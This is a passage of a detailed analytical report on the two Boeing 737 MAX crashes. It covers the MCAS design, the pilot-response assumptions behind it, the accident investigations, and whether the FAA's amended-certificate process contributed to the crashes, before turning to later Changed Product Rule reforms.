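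The assumption about pilots also affects whether a design meets the rules on single failures. European rules do not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however rare it is. The equivalent US rule on aircraft systems has no such ban, but a separate rule on flight controls requires the aircraft to be able to fly and land safely after any single failure, without exceptional skill or strength from the pilots. Boeing's analysis of the trim system, which the FAA released as *stablizer trim system* (2022), concluded that every single failure met the requirements. A design with one sensor can meet them as long as the pilots respond as assumed.

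This is somewhat circular. A failure counts as hazardous if it leaves the crew too overworked to be relied on. Boeing had assumed that the crew would respond promptly and correctly, so it had largely ruled out a hazardous rating before the tests began.

KNKT reached a similar conclusion. The nine contributing factors it listed for the Lion Air crash include Boeing's incorrect assumptions about pilots and incomplete review of the alerts, which together made relying on a single sensor seem appropriate.

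### Lion Air flight 610

The captain's speed and altitude displays on the Lion Air aircraft had been failing intermittently since 26 October 2018. On 28 October, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with one that a repair shop had miscalibrated without anyone noticing.

The maintenance manual required a test after the new sensor was installed. The engineer lacked the recommended equipment, used a permitted alternative and did not record the readings. Investigators later received photographs that were supposed to show the work, but some came from a different aircraft and another showed a time before the new sensor arrived.

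On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stall warning sounded and the stabiliser repeatedly moved nose-down. The crew stopped the movement with the cut-out switches and continued the flight. In the aircraft's log, they reported only conflicting speeds and altitudes and a warning light for the system that controls the feel of the control column. Engineers in Jakarta worked on those faults and released the aircraft.

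Flight 610 began its take-off at 06:20 local time on 29 October, with the left sensor reading about 21 degrees higher than the right. As the nose wheel lifted off, the captain's stick shaker began vibrating the column to warn of a stall and continued for most of the flight. Within 40 seconds the crew also had alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

Another alert, "AOA DISAGREE", would have warned the pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had carried it over from the previous 737 generation and meant it to be standard on the MAX. By mistake, the software showed the alert only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20 percent of airlines had bought the display, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

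The flaps reached the up position at 06:22:33, and the stabiliser moved nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to go down again. Extending them disarmed MCAS, which he could not have known because neither the manuals nor the training mentioned the system. The flaps later came back up, with no discussion of this on the cockpit recording, and MCAS activated again at 06:25:27.

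KNKT's timeline contains 26 automatic nose-down movements from then until the recording ended, about one every 15 seconds. The captain was flying, and for more than five minutes he trimmed the nose back up after each one and kept control. Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist. He began reading it more than three and a half minutes after the captain first asked for its memorised steps. After the crew reported a flight control problem, air traffic controllers gave them eight heading changes. The crew never declared an emergency, and neither pilot used the cut-out switches.

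At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, without telling him how much trimming the aircraft needed. Over the next four activations, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for ten. On the cockpit scale, where one unit is one degree and zero is fully nose-down, the stabiliser went from 5.4 to 0.3. The first officer's pull on the column eventually reached 103 pounds. The certification rules for normal handling allow a brief two-handed pull of at most 75 pounds. The recording ended at 06:31:54, one minute after the first officer said he had control.

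KNKT noted that the first officer had a history of difficulty with aircraft handling. It thought the captain's training or experience had enabled him to recognise the need for sustained trimming, and that the first officer's had not. This makes it hard to blame only the pilots or only the aircraft. The captain showed that a pilot could hold off MCAS for several minutes, but Boeing's safety assessment had relied on every qualified pilot doing so.

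### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered operators to give crews a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Crews were to counter the movement with the trim switches and then use the cut-out switches. This was an interim measure while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before that software was ready.

Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa at 08:38 local time on 10 March 2019. The left angle-of-attack reading became wrong shortly afterwards, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019), and the left stick shaker stayed on until near the end of the flight. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected, MCAS issued four nose-down commands:

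| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:40:00 | MCAS moves the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. The pilots trim back slightly, to 2.4. |
| 08:40:20 | MCAS moves it to 0.4. The pilots trim back to 2.3, then use the cut-out switches. |
| 08:40:41 | A third command has no effect, because the motor is disconnected. |
| 08:43:20 | After two brief inputs from the pilots' electric trim switches, MCAS moves the stabiliser to 1.0 and the aircraft dives. |

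The crew had identified the stabiliser as the problem within about 40 seconds and used the cut-out switches as the new procedure instructed, but the stabiliser was still well out of position when they did. The engines were close to take-off power, and the hand wheel becomes harder to turn as speed rises. The first officer tried it and said it was not working. The electric trim inputs shortly before the dive imply that the motor was connected again, which allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser a final time. The aircraft hit the ground at 08:44.

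### The dispute over the Ethiopian findings

In December 2022, the Ethiopian bureau (EAIB) published its final report, which attributed the loss of control to MCAS acting on false data from a single sensor (EAIB's *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (2022)). The US National Transportation Safety Board then took the unusual step of publishing its own comments, explaining that the Ethiopian bureau had left them out (NTSB 2022). The French investigation authority, the BEA, also responded publicly in *Safety investigation into the accident to the Boeing 737 registered ET-AVJ* (2023).

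The investigators disagreed about why the sensor had failed. According to AirInsight, the Ethiopian bureau blamed a fault in the sensor's heating, probably caused by an electrical or electronic problem. The NTSB believed that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off. It said it had given the bureau evidence for this, but the evidence did not appear in the final report. The cause matters for judging how well Boeing built the aircraft, since other aircraft might have the same electrical defect. It matters less to the case against MCAS, because a vane on the outside of an aircraft is exposed to birds and the design should have allowed for losing one.

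The Ethiopian bureau also criticised the lack of MCAS documentation for crews. The NTSB called this criticism misleading, because Boeing had sent information to all MAX operators four months before the crash. The NTSB's correction is fair, but the crew's difficulties show that sending out a procedure did not make the aircraft safe.

The French investigators put more emphasis on the crew. Thomas (2023), in *French Crash Investigator Slams Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*, reports their view that the stick shaker had put the pilots under rapidly growing stress well before MCAS activated, and that many crew failings began when the sensor was lost. The trade magazine Aviation Week also faulted the Ethiopian report for ignoring human factors.

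Accepting the French criticism does not excuse the design. The same faulty sensor set off both the stick shaker and MCAS, so a crew facing an unwanted MCAS activation from this cause was probably already under stress. Boeing's hazard assessment had not accounted for this.

### The NTSB's recommendations on pilot response

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had already concluded in September 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect a crew's response to unwanted MCAS activation. *NTSB Safety Recommendations Report Arising from the Boeing 737 MAX-8 Fatal Accidents* quotes this finding. The NTSB accepted that Boeing had based its assumptions about pilots on FAA guidance, so other aircraft might have the same problem.

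The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. The most immediate was to have Boeing reconsider every MAX failure for which it had assumed that pilots would respond at once and correctly, taking into account all the alerts they might face. The board wanted the same for other US-certified airliners, and it asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators. It also recommended developing better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, as well as cockpit tools that help a crew find the main fault among many alerts, and writing both into the FAA's requirements.

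The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that the guidance on pilots' recognition and reaction times needed updating. It pointed out that crews may be startled and may face failures they have never seen, even in training. An industry working group's report for the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) covers response times and the choice of representative pilots for tests.

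### The redesign

The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the MAX before it allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. Boeing had at first concentrated on when MCAS activated and reset. As the work continued, the FAA broadened the review to the larger trim system of which MCAS was part, and identified seven problems for Boeing and the operators to fix:

| Fault | Required change |
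|---|---|
| One false sensor reading could activate MCAS | The software compares both sensors and prevents MCAS from acting on a faulty one |
| MCAS activated again after each reset | It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and must see a low angle before it can do so again |
| Repeated movements could leave the elevators too weak to raise the nose | MCAS must stop while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column |
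| Crews could not manage the stabiliser and the many alerts | Eight new or revised emergency procedures, and additional pilot training |
| The alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most aircraft | The alert is standard on every MAX |
| A very rare computer fault could also run the stabiliser nose-down | The two flight computers check each other's trim commands and shut down erroneous ones |
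| A miscalibrated sensor could go unnoticed after repair | An independent check follows each repair, and operators had to test both sensors before returning an aircraft to service |

The first three changes would each have helped on the Lion Air flight. With the two sensors' readings 21 degrees apart, the revised MCAS should not have activated. If it had, it would have done so once instead of dozens of times, and the crew could still have raised the nose by pulling on the column.

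The FAA also commissioned a board of experts who had not worked on the original certification. In September 2019 the board discussed with Boeing how the hazard assessments for individual systems fitted with the one for the whole aircraft. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing then wrote a document to explain this, and the board accepted the analysis.

The rare computer fault played no part in either crash. Boeing and the FAA found it while reviewing the new safety analysis, and a crew could have survived it by responding in time. Under the original assumptions about pilots, that might have made the fault acceptable. But the FAA now required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the pilots carried out an emergency procedure.

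## Whether a new certificate would have prevented the crashes

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 on the same type certificate, after Boeing had rewritten MCAS. The aircraft was still legally a derivative of the 737 that the FAA certified in 1967. Boeing could therefore make MCAS much safer without a new certificate. Whether the amended certificate made it easier for the dangerous version to gain approval is a separate question.

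Grandfathering alone cannot explain the crashes. MCAS was new to the 737 with the MAX, so Boeing had no earlier approval of it to rely on, and the Changed Product Rule required Boeing to show that it met the rules, like any other change. If derivative approval contributed to the crashes, it did so less directly. Four things could have mattered: old rules that still applied elsewhere in the cockpit, a review focused mainly on what had changed, Boeing's aim of sparing pilots simulator training, and Boeing's failure to tell the FAA enough about MCAS. A new certificate would have affected each of them differently.

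### The rules that applied to the MAX

Boeing applied in January 2012 to add the 737-8 to its existing certificate, with the 737-800 as the baseline, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The report is by the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, a panel of five aviation safety experts whom the Transportation Secretary appointed after the crashes. FAA staff had no doubt that the aircraft qualified as a derivative, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that they and Boeing had followed the rules and guidance of the time.

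Boeing identified 12 of its changes as significant, including the engines and their mountings, the longer nose gear, the winglets, the tail cone and electronically controlled spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift). It covered MCAS under "system revisions" rather than giving it a separate entry.

The FAA and Boeing negotiated the certification basis between 2012 and 2015. They started from the rules for the 737-800 and applied Part 25, up to amendment 137, to the changed parts and the areas those parts affected. Boeing later adopted some even newer rules on gust and manoeuvre loads to keep certain areas common across its models. But about 40 regulations carried exceptions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives § 25.607, which covers fasteners, as a typical example.

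The FAA granted these exceptions under the part of § 21.101 for newer rules that would add little safety or would be impractical to meet. Some of the most important rules for the crashes had no listed exception at all, but this did not always mean that Boeing had applied the latest standard to the whole aircraft:

| Subject | What applied to the MAX |
|---|---|
| Effects of system failures (§ 25.1309) | The latest version of the rule, but with FAA guidance from 1988 |
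| Equipment that pilots use (§ 25.1302) | On paper, the whole aircraft met it; in practice, Boeing applied it only in part |
| Crew alerting (§ 25.1322) | Some clauses of the latest version, with exceptions for others |
| Autopilot and flight guidance (§ 25.1329) | A recent version for the whole aircraft, though the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not determine how Boeing had shown compliance |
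| Angle-of-attack sensors | Boeing had not changed them, so nobody reassessed them |

Section 25.1302 requires a manufacturer to show that trained pilots can safely do their work with the equipment in the cockpit, including when they use several systems together. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to this rule and designed no human factors tests for it. Grandfathering did not cause this omission, since the rule was recent and MCAS was new. Boeing could have made the same mistake on a new aircraft, because it designed MCAS to work without the pilots' involvement.

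### The crew-alerting exception

The exception that bears most directly on the crashes concerned crew alerting. Most modern airliners have a central system that displays faults as text messages, ranked by urgency. The 737 relies instead on separate warning lights and sounds, and pilots have to work out from these what has gone wrong.The aircraft's official data sheet did not make clear which parts of the latest § 25.1322 the MAX met. The Joint Authorities Technical Review needed considerable background knowledge to work it out. Matched against the text of the rule, its list comes to this:

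| Clause of the latest § 25.1322 | Status on the MAX |
|---|---|
| Alerts tell the crew what is wrong, and remain intelligible when there are several at once | Met |
| Warnings, which need an immediate response, form the most urgent category | Met |
| Cautions, which need immediate awareness but a later response, come next | Covered by an additional condition |
| Advisories, which need only awareness, come last | Not on the list |
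| Warnings and cautions have an order of priority within their own category | Met |
| Warnings and cautions reach the crew through at least two senses | Not on the list |
| The crew can acknowledge and silence the sound or light that calls their attention | Covered by an additional condition |
| The design limits the effects of false and nuisance alerts | Not on the list |
| Colours follow a standard code | Met |

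Boeing argued to the FAA that full compliance would be impractical, largely because of its effects on pilots. It stressed how similar the MAX was to the previous generation, the 737 NG, and warned that differences between the two could confuse crews who flew both. It also expected a modern alerting system to require more pilot training, so compliance would cost much more than the cockpit redesign alone.

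To grant the exception, the FAA had to accept that argument and agree that the older standard was adequate. It kept the old alerting rule but added two of the newer clauses as "additional design requirements and conditions", a method the FAA has used on several aircraft but never defined in its guidance.

The argument about confusing pilots has some merit. A pilot who flies an older 737 in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon is safer if a given warning means the same thing in both. But this benefit depends on the pilot having flown an older 737. Boeing assumed that the MAX would replace the NG and that experienced NG pilots would fly it. Air Canada, however, bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot, so neither gained much from a cockpit that matched the older aircraft.

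### What newer rules would have changed

With a new certificate, Boeing could not have used its earlier approval to keep the old alerting rule. It would have had to meet the current rule, § 25.1322, in full, or persuade the FAA to grant an exemption or accept another design as equally safe. This might have helped the crews, because the current rule requires a way to suppress false alerts that interfere with flying the aircraft. Pilots who could stop the stick shaker might have noticed sooner what the stabiliser was doing.

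The benefit may have been limited, though. The FAA found that the MAX's old cockpit met the clause requiring alerts to remain intelligible when several occur at once, yet the crews struggled to understand simultaneous alerts. The agency might well have accepted a new cockpit with similar problems. Better alerts would have given the crews a better chance of dealing with the MCAS failure, but they would not have prevented it, because MCAS would still have relied on a single sensor and activated repeatedly.

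The rule that mattered most for MCAS itself was § 25.1309, on the effects of system failures. A new certificate would have changed nothing here, because Boeing already had to meet the latest version of the rule. The weakness was in the FAA's guidance on how to show compliance, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review called "geriatric guidance". The manufacturer of a wholly new airliner could have used the same guidance. In 2001, an industry and government working group had recommended updating both the rule and the guidance, but the FAA had still not done so when it certified the MAX.

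The guidance behind the four-second pilot response was also old. It allowed three seconds for the pilot to react after recognising the fault, a figure that went back at least to a 1968 document on autopilots, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The panel found no studies that supported these times. The same times applied to both new and derivative aircraft.

The 737's older architecture is a more plausible cause. Each flight control function has its own computer system, and these systems are only loosely connected. Boeing built MCAS into the existing speed trim system, which used one channel at a time and did not compare sensors. A new design might have compared sensors from the beginning. But the old architecture did not force Boeing to use only one sensor, since the corrected MCAS compares both sensors on the same aircraft.

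### How the review missed the sensor

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the Changed Product Rule process worked for individual changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, system integration, or human factors. The review's clearest example is the angle-of-attack sensor.

Boeing had to assess MCAS, as a change, and whatever it affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were outside that review because they were the same as on the NG and MCAS only read their output, without affecting them. But a false reading from a sensor, which had previously caused confusing displays and a false stall warning, could now also make MCAS push the nose down.

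The panel recommended that applicants also assess "areas affecting a change". An applicant that adds software would then have to reassess any component that supplies the software with data, even one that had worked well for years in another role. The sensor's service record was evidence only of how often it failed, and MCAS had changed the consequences of a failure.

Boeing's analysis of failures across the whole aircraft had a similar gap. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing studied what it considered the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. It had already rated this combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But in both crashes a single false reading was enough. MCAS had made this simpler and more likely failure far more dangerous, which Boeing could not see by studying only the worst case.

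In its human factors analysis, Boeing also reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how pilots would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, and it did not fully reassess the crew's workload after adding MCAS. A change can look harmless when engineers assess it as software, yet make an existing emergency much harder for the pilots to handle.

The legal wording only partly explains these gaps. The panel understood § 21.101 as intended to work from the top down, with the applicant assuming that a change affects the whole aircraft until it shows otherwise. Boeing instead worked from the bottom up, presenting each change separately and showing that it met each rule, and the FAA accepted this. The guidance did little to discourage this approach, because key terms such as "affect" had no clear definition and FAA officials disagreed about how to apply the rule.

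The guidance on when a change is substantial focused on large structural changes and did not treat new software, or a new role for the pilots, as something that could require a new certificate. The FAA also had no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support newer safety features. The panel wanted both gaps filled.

A new certificate would have made these oversights less likely. The FAA would have had to find that every part of the aircraft met the rules, including the sensors, and Boeing could not have excluded the sensors from the project. But Boeing could still have argued that the sensor was unchanged and submitted its earlier test results. These would have correctly shown that the sensor worked as intended, but not what MCAS would do with a false reading. Finding that out required analysing MCAS and the sensor together, which was also possible under an amended certificate.

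The panel's evidence is strong on how the review worked but weaker on what would have happened under a different one. The panel examined Boeing's compliance documents for two weeks and questioned staff from Boeing and the FAA, but it looked only at the flight controls and finished before the final accident reports came out. Its recommendations are also a collection of members' views, because the FAA did not ask for a consensus.

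### The aim of avoiding simulator training

Boeing designed the MAX so that pilots of the older 737 could qualify with level B training, which doesn't require a simulator. This gave Boeing a reason to avoid drawing attention to new features.

In a formal paper on pilot training, the FAA warned that the combined effect of the differences between the NG and the MAX might require more than level B training. Boeing replied that it had not assessed the combined effect for its earlier derivatives and that the FAA's guidance did not require it to. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA accepted this reply on 26 January 2016. Boeing had read the guidance correctly, but its reply was a poor answer to a question about safety because neither point showed that the combined differences were small.

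The timing made matters worse, because about two months later Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Around the same time, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, and it had no formal process for getting engineers, training specialists and others to agree to the removal. The FAA board that evaluated pilot training that summer was not fully aware of MCAS, and it approved level B training.

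Simulator training would not necessarily have prepared pilots for MCAS. An instructor can only teach a failure that the manufacturer has described, and the existing training for a runaway stabiliser did not cover how much harder the manual trim wheel is to turn at high speed. But if the FAA had known how MCAS worked and had required a simulator session, crews would have had at least one chance to see the failure before facing it on a passenger flight.

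A new type certificate would not have removed Boeing's motive to keep pilot training cheap, because airlines wanted that whatever certificate the aircraft had. Boeing could still have sought a shared pilot rating, as it had for the 757 and 767. But getting one and offering cheap training would have been much harder, because the newer cockpit rules would have applied in full and made the MAX less like the NG.

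### What the FAA knew about MCAS

FAA staff knew that MCAS existed. They saw it in flight tests, and some received briefings about it. But separate groups received the information in pieces, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the agency's technical staff could not have learned from Boeing's certification documents which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

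Boeing also did not keep its safety documents up to date with the design. Its safety assessment covered revision C of the software requirements, in which MCAS worked only at high speed. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing did not update the assessment for either revision, because it considered high speed the critical case, and it left the expansion to low speeds out of its certification plans. The FAA received the preliminary safety assessment just before starting its own test flights, too late to influence the design. The agency received only a summary of the hazard analysis, and the assumptions behind the analysis stayed in Boeing's internal documents.

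The amended certificate contributed to this because many of the documents Boeing submitted were revisions of the ones for the NG. Engineers who add a function to old documents describe it wherever it affects an existing system, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several documents. No single safety assessment covered MCAS as a complete function. For a new aircraft, Boeing would probably have had to write a fuller description from scratch, which would have been easier for the FAA to follow.

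Delegation made it less likely that anyone at the FAA would connect the separate pieces of information. The FAA at first kept 58 of the project's 93 detailed certification plans and delegated the other 35 to authorised Boeing employees. It delegated more as the project went on, including safety documents related to MCAS. In 2019 the FAA office that oversaw this work had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while the Boeing organisation it oversaw had about 1,500. The office assigned only two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

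In October 2015, while the MAX was in development, an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA's oversight of delegation. According to the Special Committee's summary, the audit found that the FAA had no comprehensive way of deciding how many staff it needed to oversee companies with delegated authority, and that inspectors and engineers lacked adequate guidance and tools for focusing on the greatest risks. These were faults in the FAA's whole system of delegation, and the inspector general did not tie them to amended certificates.

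The two expert panels judged the FAA's part in the MAX programme differently. The Special Committee thought the agency had chosen an appropriate level of involvement in each part of the project. It pointed out that the FAA kept responsibility for approving the flight control system, including MCAS, for several years before delegating it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS.

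Both could be right, since an agency can make a reasonable decision on the information it has and still lack the information that matters. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a plausible account of what better information would have done. MCAS used the stabiliser, which normally trims the aircraft, to change how heavy the control column felt. The panel thought that if FAA specialists had understood this, they would probably have required a formal paper on the new use, and that the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, the pilots' main means of raising the nose.

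The panel also could not rule out that MCAS and related functions amounted to a system for identifying or preventing a stall. If they did, the FAA's existing guidance would not have allowed a single failure to trigger them by mistake. The FAA could have raised this under the rules it already had, but only if its specialists knew that MCAS depended on one sensor.

Federal prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. A federal judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the request of the Justice Department, which had reached a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing.

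Of the four possible causes, poor disclosure probably did the most damage, because it kept the FAA from correcting the others. A new certificate would have done little to fix it. The FAA also delegates work on new aircraft, and Boeing used the same delegated organisation for the 787, which was a new type. A company that omits a function from its updated plans for a derivative can also omit it from its plans for a new aircraft.

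Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a version of it. The 767 and the 737 have separate type certificates, so Boeing's confidence in MCAS came partly from an aircraft with a different certificate. Requiring a new certificate for the MAX would not obviously have changed that.

### The Special Committee's view

The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether a new type certificate would have led to more scrutiny of the 737 MAX 8 and whether it would have produced a safer aircraft. The experts all answered no to both questions.

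The committee took a similar view of amended certificates in general. It reasoned that the FAA uses the same structured process for new and amended certificates, and that what matters is whether the aircraft meets a high enough safety standard. Amended certificates can improve safety by letting manufacturers replace ageing aircraft sooner with better versions. The committee also noted that amendments are common. Regulators had amended the certificate for Airbus's A320 family 43 times and the 737's 13 times. The number of amendments is therefore a poor guide to whether a design has become unsafe.

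The experts' claim that a new certificate would not have changed the level of scrutiny is mostly convincing for MCAS. Boeing had to certify MCAS either way, using the same guidance and the same delegated staff. But the committee acknowledged that a new certificate would have required Boeing to certify every unchanged part again, including the angle-of-attack sensors and the old alerting system, so there would probably have been some extra scrutiny. A more defensible claim is that this scrutiny would have been spread over thousands of parts that had nothing to do with the crashes, and might not have reached the connection between the sensors and MCAS.

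The committee did not think the existing process was good enough. It wanted more attention to how a changed item interacts with the rest of the aircraft, and to how accumulated changes affect the crew's ability to cope. It also warned that old assumptions may not hold after repeated adaptations to a system. It agreed with the Joint Authorities Technical Review on these points. The two panels differed mainly in how serious they thought the problem was, and in whether an old design should sometimes have to be replaced by a new one.

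The experts' unanimity is weaker evidence than it might seem. The committee described its work as collaborative and said its job was not to find fault. Many of the people it consulted came from the FAA, Boeing and other manufacturers, all of which had an interest in keeping amended certificates. That interest does not make them wrong, and the committee also heard from unions and NASA. But nobody tested their answer against a comparable aircraft that had gone through the full process.

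### The 787 and the choice of aircraft

The Boeing 787, which received a new certificate in 2011, is the nearest thing to a test of whether a new certificate would have prevented the crashes. Regulators grounded it worldwide in January 2013 after two incidents with its new lithium-ion batteries. The NTSB found that Boeing had made flawed assumptions in its safety assessment, that Boeing's authorised representatives and the FAA had both missed critical deficiencies, and that FAA oversight had been inadequate. The staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure point out that these findings closely resemble their own on the MAX.

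In the battery case, a full review under current rules was not enough to keep the same company and regulator from making the same kinds of mistakes. This makes it hard to believe that the amended certificate was the main reason for those mistakes on the MAX. But one case cannot show how often new certificates fail, and a battery is very different from a flight control system.

The House staff draw a much harsher conclusion than the Special Committee. They call the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and blame regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. They also argue that if an aircraft can comply with the regulations and still crash twice in five months, the regulatory system is fundamentally flawed. The staff had far better access to internal evidence than either expert panel, including an estimated 600,000 pages of records,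 although they all worked for one party. Their argument is a serious objection to treating compliance as proof of safety, but it applies equally to aircraft with new and amended certificates.

It is also uncertain whether the MAX complied with every rule. The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked the FAA to review the aircraft's compliance with three of them, covering the autopilot, the flight manual and stall demonstrations. If the aircraft violated any of these, the FAA could have enforced the rule without requiring a new certificate.

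The need for a new certificate could have made a much larger difference if it had led Boeing to build a different aircraft. The Special Committee asked what would have happened if Boeing had sought a new certificate for the same aircraft, but Boeing might not have built that aircraft if it had known in 2011 that new engines would mean a new certificate. It chose to update the 737 because this was quicker and cheaper than designing a replacement, and much of that advantage came from keeping the old cockpit, evidence and pilot rating. Without that advantage, an entirely new airliner would have looked more attractive. An aircraft designed around large engines could have had longer landing gear and a better place to mount the engines, and might never have needed MCAS.

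Requiring a new certificate would probably have prevented these two crashes, but only because a different aircraft would have replaced the MAX, and nobody can now know what faults that aircraft would have had. Boeing would still have faced the same competition from Airbus and the same demand for cheap training. It would have certified the new aircraft through the same delegated organisation, with the same outdated guidance on failures and pilot reaction times.

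## How regulators are revising the test for a new design

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, a month after the FAA let the MAX fly again. Section 117 required the agency to reconsider the Changed Product Rule. The FAA has since sought advice on when a changed aircraft should need a new certificate, what the rule's key terms mean, and how to judge a change by its effect on the whole aircraft.

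An international working group of regulators published its recommendations in December 2022. In April 2024 the FAA set up a committee to evaluate some of them. Most of its members came from manufacturers, trade associations and firms that modify aircraft, while FAA and foreign officials gave technical support. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) contains the committee's first 14 recommendations, and the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026) adds more than two dozen.

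The members know how the rule works in practice, but their employers will have to comply with whatever replaces it. The members also worked quickly. Textron Aviation supported the 2024 report but complained that the text kept changing until days before the vote, and warned that some of the wording might contain errors.

### The crew-alerting deadline

From 27 December 2022, the Act also barred the FAA from certifying an airliner unless its cockpit alerting system distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to deal with first. The 737's separate lights and sounds did not do this, and the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the shortest and longest versions of the MAX, were still waiting for approval.

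Congress relaxed the deadline in late December 2022 by exempting aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the Act became law. In exchange, it required the whole MAX fleet to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other measurements, and a way for pilots to shut off the stall warning and overspeed alerts. The timetable for both changes starts when the FAA certifies the MAX 10.

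This was much like the compromise the FAA made when it first certified the MAX. Boeing could keep the old alerting system but had to add to it. The additions are better targeted this time, because a false stall warning had distracted both crews for most of their flights, and another source of data makes it easier to tell which sensor is wrong.

### A fixed point of comparison

Manufacturers have usually decided whether a change is substantial by comparing the new version with a recent baseline product, so an aircraft can change greatly over several generations without needing a new certificate.

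The working group proposed comparing the changed design with a reference type design instead. The reference would be the original design, or a later one for which the manufacturer has shown that the entire aircraft complies with the rules. The working group believes that § 21.19 was always meant to work this way. For the MAX, the comparison would have moved from the 737-800 back to the first 737, unless Boeing had fully recertified a model in between.

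The FAA committee generally opposed the idea. It thought manufacturers would avoid improvements that might take them over the limit, and that a single reference point could be an economic barrier to new models. It also pointed out that aircraft families branch. For example, a manufacturer may develop a passenger model and a freighter separately, and measuring both from the same ancestor could be misleading.

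The committee therefore wanted to let one certificate have several reference designs. If a manufacturer had changed an aircraft a great deal since the original but brought an intermediate model fully up to date, later models could be compared with that one. This would give manufacturers a reason to recertify a whole aircraft before the law required it.

The two groups disagreed about how complete such an update had to be. The working group wanted the whole aircraft to meet all the rules in force when the manufacturer applied, with no exceptions. In 2024 the committee wanted to allow some older rules as long as the design met the safety objectives of the newer ones. By 2026 it had accepted that the rules in force on a single date should apply to the entire aircraft, although the FAA could still grant exemptions and make findings of equivalent safety, as it can for a new certificate.

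The committee also proposed five cases in which a manufacturer would not need a new certificate, however extensive the change:

- design changes to correct an unsafe condition;
- changes needed to meet rules on emissions, noise or fuel efficiency;
- versions for special uses, such as firefighting or carrying oversized cargo;
- changes for which the manufacturer applies within five years of the new rule taking effect;
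- "other changes found to be acceptable to the FAA".

Some exceptions are reasonable, because without them the owner of an old certificate might be unable to add even a useful safety feature once the aircraft had passed the limit. But the last exception is open-ended, so the FAA would decide how strict the rule is in practice.

Manufacturers of aircraft already near or over the limit could also increase thrust, weight, wing area and other dimensions by up to another 10 percent each, with no expiry date. The committee calls this grandfathering. It would exempt some of the oldest designs from the reform, even though the reform is aimed largely at older aircraft.

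### One threshold or several

The simplest test for a substantial change would be a single number, such as a maximum increase in weight. The committee rejected this because aircraft have grown by very different amounts without, in its view, needing to be investigated again from scratch:

| Aircraft | Growth the committee cites | Other changes it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus single-aisle family | About 30 percent in weight and thrust | A longer fuselage |
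| Cessna 560XL | Up to 87 percent in weight and thrust | Fuselage and wingspan about 20 percent longer |
| Piper J-3 Cub | 188 percent in thrust under one certificate | None |

A low limit would require new certificates for aircraft whose old evidence is still mostly valid, while a very high one would let manufacturers keep amending certificates long after they should have replaced them. The regulators' working group raised a similar concern, noting that a manufacturer that left room for growth in its original design could make a large increase with little redesign, while another might need extensive work for a smaller one.

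These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. They show that regulators did not require new certificates, and the committee infers that none were needed. But the committee also admits that manufacturers and regulators have applied § 21.19 inconsistently and sometimes failed to consider it at all. Some of the aircraft in its sample may have kept their certificates because nobody considered whether they needed new ones.

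In place of a single number, the committee proposed five characteristics. For large airliners, a change would be substantial if it affected at least three of them. The committee tried the test on past projects, including one unnamed airliner that it compared with a much earlier version:

| Characteristic | What counts | The unnamed airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Main layout or construction | For example, moving the engines from tail to wing, or going from all metal to all composite | No |
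| Airframe dimensions | For example, fuselage length up more than 40 percent, or wing area up more than 30 percent | Yes: length up 41 percent, wing area up 40 percent |
| Systems | Accumulated changes that extensively alter the architecture of critical systems, or critical aspects of how the crew works with the aircraft | No: the committee calls most of them evolutionary |
| Propulsion | A different principle, such as a jet in place of a propeller | No |
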